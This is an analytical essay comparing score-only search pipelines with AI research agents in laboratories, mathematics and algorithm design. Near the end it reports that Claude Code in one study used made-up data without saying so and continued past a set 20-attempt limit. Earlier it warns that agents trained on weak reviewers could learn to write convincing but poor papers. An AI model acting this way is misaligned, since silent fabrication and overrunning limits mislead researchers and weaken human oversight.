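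Three of the seven discoveries they present repeat earlier findings, and they describe the other four as new contributions. The most original concerns neurons in a region that Alzheimer's disease attacks early. As mice age, these neurons make less of the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal on the inside of the cell. Immune cells may therefore remove neurons that are still alive. A second set of mouse data showed the same pattern more weakly, and so did data from people with Alzheimer's. This evidence is all correlational. Testing whether the missing proteins cause the neurons' loss would require restoring the proteins and seeing whether the neurons survive.

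People also influenced the results more than one would expect with an autonomous system. The findings changed with how scientists prepared the data and worded the goal. In one case, the researchers ran Kosmos for 35 cycles, preferred its findings from cycle 8, rewrote the titles and summaries, and had it produce a final report from those.

### Working laboratories and the people in them

The Chalmers system, an updated version of the robot scientist Eve, does its own experiments. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* that once people have defined the system's scope, it needs no intellectual input from them. People still prepared chemical stocks, sometimes moved yeast plates between machines, carried files to computers that were not on the network, and reviewed each experiment for safety.

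The system uses a language model for only a minority of its scientific decisions. A logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and a statistical model linked the patterns to the levels of amino acids in the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, and a fixed rule picked the one with the highest weight for each amino acid. A language model then designed an experiment to test each chosen hypothesis. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that hand-written rules could have replaced the language model in some steps, although writing them would have taken experts more time.

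The system evaluated nine hypotheses. Each predicted that adding a nutrient would change its level inside yeast cells, and that this would make the yeast more or less resistant to some stress. In three of the nine, resistance changed in the predicted direction and a control substance did not have the same effect. The nutrient's level inside the cells also changed as predicted in only one of those three, which found that the amino acid arginine makes caffeine more toxic to yeast.

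A success rate of one in nine is not necessarily bad for new biology, and some of the failures were interesting. After a prediction about formic acid failed, the system used the data to propose that another compound, aminoadipate, would protect the cells, and aminoadipate partly did. The system rejected the ninth hypothesis without a new experiment because an earlier experiment had already produced the relevant data. Fedus and Midha want autonomous laboratories to record failures in this way, and this system did so with a mostly fixed procedure.

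The measurements could show whether yeast grew better with aminoadipate, but not whether the finding mattered. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Ross King, the study's senior author, says people remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials from powders, has been running for three years and still needs people to deal with basic physical faults. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the robots stop, and a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). OpenAI's researchers intervene in a similar way when their agents go wrong. An AI agent interprets the A-Lab's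 results and proposes the next experiments, while people improve the machines and set the direction of research.

The A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still have to verify what it makes. Suppose a material used to take 100 hours to make and measure and five hours to verify. Making and measuring it 100 times as fast cuts the total from 105 hours to six, so the whole process is about 17 times as fast. Skipping verification would save five of the remaining six hours, at some risk. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

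### What agents compete with here

A pipeline that only maximises a score can't do the work that Robin and Kosmos do, because that work has no automatic score. Their success shows that agents can be useful where such a pipeline can't, which is a good commercial reason to build agents and part of what investors in autonomous laboratories are paying for. It can't show that agents would outperform a pipeline on problems that do have a score.

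The real competitors of autonomous scientists are people with ordinary software, proposal tools, and fixed procedures like the one at Chalmers. Hit rates such as three drugs out of five don't show which does better, because oncologists choosing from the same list without Co-Scientist might have found two, or four. A fair test would give two groups of biologists the same disease, laboratory budget and deadline, let only one use an agent, and have outside experts judge the results without knowing which group produced them.

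The cases also give little support to Gwern's economic claim that laboratories will gain by taking people out of the process. With Co-Scientist, Kosmos and the A-Lab, people caught errors or chose among results, and no automatic check could have replaced them. A laboratory that stopped reviewing its agents' work would publish faster but, judging by the 117 papers, it would also publish many claims that its own files contradicted. Competition might push some laboratories to stop reviewing anyway, particularly if universities and funders reward the number of papers.

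### Whether the gap will close

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, advise scientists that agents are most efficient where people can check a result against a criterion set in advance. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A similar gap appears within Kosmos's reports, between the analyses that others could reproduce and the interpretations built on them.

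Models may keep improving at open-ended tasks while the gap between their success on those tasks and on checkable ones grows. Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist against models from early 2025 and expect substantially better hypotheses from newer ones. Kinniment and colleagues also report progress on tasks that are hard to score. But if success on checkable tasks rises from 40% to 90% while success on open-ended ones rises from 10% to 30%, the gap doubles from 30 to 60 percentage points, even though the open-ended success rate triples. For a laboratory deciding how much of an AI's work to check, the success rate on open-ended tasks matters more than the gap. At 30%, the laboratory has to review everything, and at 98% it could probably get by with spot checks.

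Developers are also trying to train models on open-ended work. Lange and colleagues point to research that trains AI scientists with rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a model can mark as met or not. If a rubric captured what makes research good, models could practise research much as they practise mathematics. But the model that judges the work has to be better than the automatic reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' study, because an agent that learned from a reviewer like that would get better at writing convincing papers, not necessarily at doing good research.

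Laboratory results are much harder to game, but they arrive slowly and settle only part of the question. An agent could learn within weeks that KIRA6 slows the growth of some leukaemia cells in a dish. Finding out whether the drug was worth pursuing might take years of studies in animals and patients.

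## Sciences in which score-only pipelines may stay competitive

Score-only pipelines suit problems that meet four conditions: the score captures the goal, each evaluation is fast and uses few resources (a program can judge a packing rule in less than a minute), a model can write every candidate as a program or some other exact structure, and people have fixed the question in advance. Agents benefit from these conditions too, so a pipeline is a serious competitor on such problems but not necessarily the better choice.

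### What a pipeline needs from a problem

A score-only pipeline improves whatever its score measures and cannot detect when the score measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results includes a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes time proportional to n log n for a signal of n numbers. The new one raises the logarithm to a power very slightly below 1, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use it in practice soon. A score based on how running time grows would rank the new algorithm higher, while one based on seconds on a real computer would almost certainly rank the old one higher. Researchers therefore have to choose between these measures before the search starts.

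The score also has to reward partial progress. A packing rule can improve by a tenth of a percent at a time, and these small gains can guide the search. A proof checker, by contrast, gives a proof that fails at its last step the same score as nonsense.

Cheap evaluation matters because pipelines waste most of their attempts. In the 100-iteration runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the winning program was typically only four generations from the starting program in programming contests and six in mathematics, so most of the other attempts did not lead to it.

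Speed matters too, because a pipeline can't build on a candidate until its score comes back. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, OpenEvolve went through about 60 generations on each of its three islands. If every evaluation were a three-week experiment, 60 generations would take nearly three and a half years, however many laboratories worked in parallel.

The third condition excludes most explanations. A model can write down a packing rule, a circuit or a molecule completely, and a computer can run or measure it. This isn't true of a theory of why some neurons die early, although it might be true of a program that predicts which ones will die.

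A score-only pipeline needs a fixed question because its evaluator must exist before the search begins. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, gave Claude Code papers on eleven published algorithms and let it choose which measure and dataset to work on. In one case, it found that an older method beat the paper's own method on the chosen dataset, so it tried to beat the older one instead. A pipeline whose evaluator used the paper's method as the standard would have kept trying to beat the weaker method. But in some of the experiments, Claude Code started with a dataset that Suwannik thought too small to be reliable, and Suwannik had to tell it to switch.

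### A break-even price for one evaluation

Of the four conditions, the price of an evaluation is the easiest to put a number on. Let M be what a system spends on its language model, N the number of formal evaluations it uses, and v the price of one evaluation. A pipeline (p) and an agent (a) cost the same in total when

M_p + N_p × v = M_a + N_a × v

which gives a break-even price of

v = (M_a − M_p) / (N_p − N_a)

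In the bin-packing runs with the GLM model, model usage cost $0.69 for the OpenEvolve pipeline's 180 evaluations and $4.48 for the AgenticEvolve agents' 90. The total costs are therefore equal when each evaluation costs $3.79 / 90, or about $0.042. At one cent per evaluation, OpenEvolve costs $2.49 in total and AgenticEvolve costs $5.38. At ten cents, OpenEvolve costs $18.69 and AgenticEvolve costs $13.48.

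If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, four cents buys about 50 minutes of computing. Peng and colleagues stopped any packing program that ran for more than 60 seconds. On the task they studied, the complete pipeline run was clearly cheaper.

The calculation assumes that the agent's own tests use almost no computing. If it always ran the maximum of ten before each submission, and each used a tenth as much computing as a formal evaluation, its 90 submissions would use as much computing as the pipeline's 180, and the agent would cost more at any price.

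The agent's rules also used fewer bins, by an average of 1.08% of the theoretical minimum. For a company that needs at least 100,000 bins, that would save about 1,080 bins, which is surely worth more than $3.79. But with only five runs of each system, a gap this large could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

A fairer comparison uses only what the agent needed to match the pipeline's final result, which was 17 evaluations and about $0.96 of spending on the model. The break-even price per evaluation then falls to $0.27 / 163, or about $0.0017, enough for two minutes on the same processor core. This figure is rough because Peng and colleagues read the evaluations and the spending from separate curves, but it depends much less on tests being free. Even with ten tests before every submission, the agent would save on computing unless each test cost about 96% as much as an evaluation.

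GLM on bin packing was also the pipeline's best case. In the other five combinations of model and problem, the agent matched the pipeline's final result for less than the cost of a complete pipeline run, so no evaluation price would make the pipeline cheaper. OpenEvolve is a weak baseline, and a simpler pipeline might do better. Still, the experiment suggests that pipelines have an advantage only when an evaluation costs no more than a few cents.

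That range will probably change. If language models became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the first break-even price would fall from 4.2 cents to 0.42 cents, which favours agents. Faster simulators favour pipelines: one that cut the price of an evaluation from $5 to a tenth of a cent would make pipelines competitive on a new problem.

### How the fields compare

The table applies these conditions to nine kinds of work. A "good" rating means that a pipeline could plausibly match an agent for the same money on much of the work, "fair" means on some of it, and "poor" means on very little. The ratings are rough because direct comparisons exist for only a few of the nine.

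| Kind of work | Does a score capture the goal? | Cost of one check | Prospects for pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions | Yes, for records | Often far below a cent | Good |
| Proofs | Only once the proof is complete | Usually little | Poor |
| Algorithms | Mostly | Seconds to hours of computing | Fair |
| Processor code | Yes, if it also tests correctness | Seconds of computing | Fair |
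| Chip design | For single circuits | Minutes to days of simulation | Fair |
| Materials | In part | Little in simulation, a lot in a laboratory | Fair for screening, poor for making them |
| Drug design | In part | Little in simulation, a lot in a laboratory | Fair for molecules, poor for choosing targets |
| Laboratory biology | Seldom | Days or weeks of work | Poor |
| Machine-learning research | For tuning | Minutes to weeks of computing | Good for tuning, poor for new ideas |

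### Record-breaking curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists are interested in solutions that can be written as fractions. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for example, has the solution x = 3, y = 5, and a standard procedure turns that solution into infinitely many others. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate the rest in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

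The record stood at 28 from 2006 to 2024, when two mathematicians raised it to 29. In August 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30, then one of rank at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record in days, after a search that had taken mathematicians years. The record is now at least 32.

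The results are very easy to check. The entry for the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, which Howell submitted on August 23, lists 31 solutions. Anyone can put them into the equation to confirm that they fit. To confirm that they are independent, a computer calculates

R = det(⟨P_i, P_j⟩)

Here ⟨P_i, P_j⟩, called the height pairing, is a number that measures how two solutions are related, and det is the determinant of the table of all these numbers. If R is not zero, none of the solutions depends on the others. For this curve, R is about 5.5 × 10³⁹. The page *Rank ≥ 32*, on mathematician Andrej Dujella's website, lists 32 solutions for a curve that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li found in 2026.

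The search needed checks that cost almost nothing. Li estimates that the searchers have gone through about 10¹⁹ curves, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that only three had a rank of at least 32. Even at a trillionth of a dollar per curve, the search would have cost $10 million.

The search meets every condition for a score-only pipeline, but it had 10¹⁹ candidates, which were too many, and each took too little compute, for a language model to write them one by one. An ordinary program must have generated nearly all of them. The important step was choosing where to look. All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. For years only one such surface was known to be useful, but Li has found several more since August.

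Epoch AI posed the rank-30 problem in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it. Epoch AI now lists the problem as solved by AI, but the record came from the old technique. The score measured rank, not whether the method offered new insight. A search like this also can't settle the larger question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Mathematicians interviewed by Quanta Magazine saw no sign that any person or computer knew how to approach that question.

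Score-driven search has good prospects for setting records in a space that someone already understands, though the fixed search rule deserves only part of the credit. On the circle-packing problem, Vesper's coding agents beat OpenEvolve by testing and repairing their programs before submitting them.

### Proofs from a single prompt

Most of the mathematics AI produced in 2026 did not come from searches like this. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and on October 6 it published 722 papers with results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

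This method fits neither category neatly. It had no archive of scored candidates and no search rule, so it was not a score-only pipeline. The model decided how to attack each question, using about three hours of computing on average, but a person chose the questions and the agents did not run laboratory experiments. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Those results resemble the work of an evaluator-scored agent, with the proof checker as the evaluator.

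The release does resemble a pipeline in that OpenAI tried thousands of problems and published the 9% that worked. Leech and colleagues put the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that an earlier set of ten results, from August, needed about $2,000 of tokens in total, or about $200 each. That figure covers only the tokens needed to find those ten solutions.

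Score-only search is best suited to finding single objects, such as a counterexample that refutes a general claim. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372. These figures suggest that search for constructions was a minority route. They are not an exact measure of what pipelines could have done, because a mathematician can reach a counterexample by argument alone, and searches also find better bounds, which are not counterexamples.

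A score would have been little help in reaching one of the strongest results in the release, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that none has a real part above 7/8. On November 20, Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

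No proof had ever moved the boundary below 1, so a pipeline that used the boundary as its score, with lower being better, would have given every failed attempt the same score and had nothing to build on. Another paper in the release settles whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two new results from the release. A pipeline that scored only finished proofs of the main theorem would have given those results no credit.

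A proof checker perfectly captures the goal of truth, provided the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. This is easy to confirm for the zeta result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Proof checkers do not measure human understanding, which Aaronson wants to keep at the centre of the subject. He expects practical uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in these papers.

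Pipelines have poor prospects here, and this is the most secure judgement in the table. They may still help with a larger proof, for instance by finding an object that one step requires.

### Algorithms and chips

Score-only pipelines and discovery agents are more closely matched in work on algorithms. *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as deciding which warehouses to open and how much to ship from each. Each system had up to 12 hours per problem on two sets of 60 problems from public collections. The systems had to beat the best known solution or, for some problems, find a first valid one.

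AutoMIP, Codex and Loop are agents. AutoEoH uses a coding agent to write the evaluator, then runs EoH, a score-only pipeline, with that evaluator. EvoX here is a framework for evolutionary search, unrelated to the pipeline of the same name in the processor-code comparison.

| System | Successes, linear problems | Successes, nonlinear problems | Average tokens per linear problem |
|---|---|---|---|
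| AutoMIP | 31 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0.73 million |
| Codex | 29 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 1.08 million |
| Loop | 25 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 1.31 million |
| AutoEoH | 26 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 2.00 million |
| EvoX | 15 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 2.30 million |

On the linear problems, AutoEoH had one more success than Loop and five fewer than AutoMIP, a gap small enough to be luck. On the nonlinear problems it was 23 behind, too large a gap to be luck, possibly because each problem has its own structure, which an agent can study before choosing a method. AutoEoH also used almost three times as many tokens as AutoMIP on the linear problems, so it had no efficiency advantage there to offset its weaker results.

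AutoMIP's advantage comes from structure as well as freedom. It keeps a pool of untried ideas and a tree of saved experiments, and when one direction stalls, it picks the next idea from the pool at random. On 20 of the linear problems, the full system succeeded 15 times, compared with 12 without the pool and 10 without the tree. This suggests that an agent can benefit from a few fixed rules about what to try next.

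In Suwannik's study, Claude Code reported improving all eleven algorithms, each within a working day, and making one of them 193 times faster. Suwannik accepted these figures without running the programs separately. Suwannik chose most of the papers because their code could run within 30 seconds, which is also ideal for a pipeline. The study didn't include a pipeline for comparison, so it shows that agents can handle this kind of work easily, but not that they do it better.

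Score-only pipelines have a fair chance of staying competitive in algorithm design, and a better chance with small heuristics that run in seconds than with hard planning problems. The evidence on processor code is also mixed. AgentDiscover beat every pipeline at every level of spending, but CORAL, which also uses agents, lost to the pipeline EvoX.

Chip design has a strict test of correctness, since a redesigned circuit must give the same outputs as the original. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and that Google adopted the change for a future version of its AI chip. The gain was modest, because other design software found the same saving later in the process. A pipeline can be useful for a single circuit like this, which is quick to simulate. Simulating a whole chip takes far longer,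 and the design must balance speed, heat, area and cost, which are hard to reduce to one number. Faster simulators, such as those Vinci sells, could make pipelines suitable for more problems.

### Where checking needs a laboratory

A chemist's agent could cut the number of laboratory experiments from, say, 180 to 17 only if a simulation predicted their results well. A system that managed this would be the obvious choice where each check is a laboratory experiment.

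In materials science, score-only pipelines have fair prospects for screening candidates but poor ones for working out how to make a material. Simulations like those Periodic Labs plans to run give each candidate a number, which a pipeline could use for screening. Making the best candidates in a furnace is slow, and a model like Neon could make the measurements more reliable but not faster.

Drug design also has some steps that are easier to score than others. Once researchers have chosen a target, software can score how well a molecule should bind to it, and a pipeline can search for molecules with better scores. Choosing the target, or judging whether a drug is safe enough, is much harder to score. For example, a score based only on the first leukaemia cell line would have missed KIRA6's poor results on two of the other lines.

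Laboratory biology often has no number to maximise. The purpose of the Chalmers system was to find out which hypotheses about yeast were true, and searching for the highest score would not have served it. The system still relied mostly on fixed procedures, which may remain useful in biology even where score-only pipelines have almost no future.

### Machine-learning research

In machine learning research, a model's error on unseen text is a good measure of whether a new batch size works, but a poor measure of which research direction will matter in two years. Fixed search has good prospects for tuning. The classical optimiser TPE kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 on that task, though TPE contains no language model.

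Ordinary programs do best when a candidate is just a few numbers and checks cost next to nothing, as in the search for curves. Agents have the advantage when checks cost more than a few cents or when the problem rewards investigation. That leaves score-only pipelines built on language models with problems where producing a good candidate requires writing code but testing it costs a fraction of a cent. FunSearch's bin packing was one such problem, and even there AgenticEvolve's agents found better rules.

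### Results that people can audit

A pipeline could perform worse than agents and still stay in use if buyers or regulators wanted to know exactly how a result was produced. Pipelines suit this need because the code around the model handles every candidate, so it can record each prompt, program and score without relying on the model's description of its work. Pelleriti and colleagues used such records to rerun old prompts and see whether the same improvement would recur. Since a winning program usually has only a handful of ancestors, a person could read all of them in order.

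An agent's decisions are harder to trace. In half of AgenticEvolve's runs on packing and scheduling, at least one agent's conversation grew so long that the system had it summarized and started a new conversation from the summary. An auditor could still read the original conversation, but would have to work out which parts the agent still had available when it made a later choice.

Evidence that anyone chooses a pipeline for this reason is hard to find. The nearest example is from Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues say that Google preferred AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines over a deep reinforcement learning approach, partly because engineers could read the rule, debug it and predict what it would do. This shows that Google valued a readable result, but not that it preferred a pipeline to an agent, because the alternative was a neural network and an agent would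 also have written readable code.

In many fields, people can audit a result without knowing how it was found. Thirty-two independent rational points on an elliptic curve prove that its rank is at least 32, regardless of who or what found them. A proof in Lean can also be checked without knowing where it came from. A drug regulator looks mainly at evidence about the drug itself, such as trial results, and much less at how the company found the molecule.

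Mathematicians have asked the companies that run agents to be more open about the process. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish its October results, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the October results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. More pressure of this kind would probably lead to better records of what agents do rather than a return to pipelines.

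Agents can keep good records if someone tells them to. Suwannik had Claude Code save the code and results of every attempt, along with the hypothesis behind it and what had changed. Claude Code still sometimes used the wrong data files or made-up data without saying so, and Suwannik had to catch these mistakes. In one experiment, it was supposed to stop after 20 attempts but continued to 38 because it had not yet beaten the published result.

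A fixed program would have stopped at 20. A buyer can get that guarantee and still use an agent. Peng and colleagues let their agents decide what to test and what to build on, but the surrounding program counted submissions and ended each agent's run after 30.
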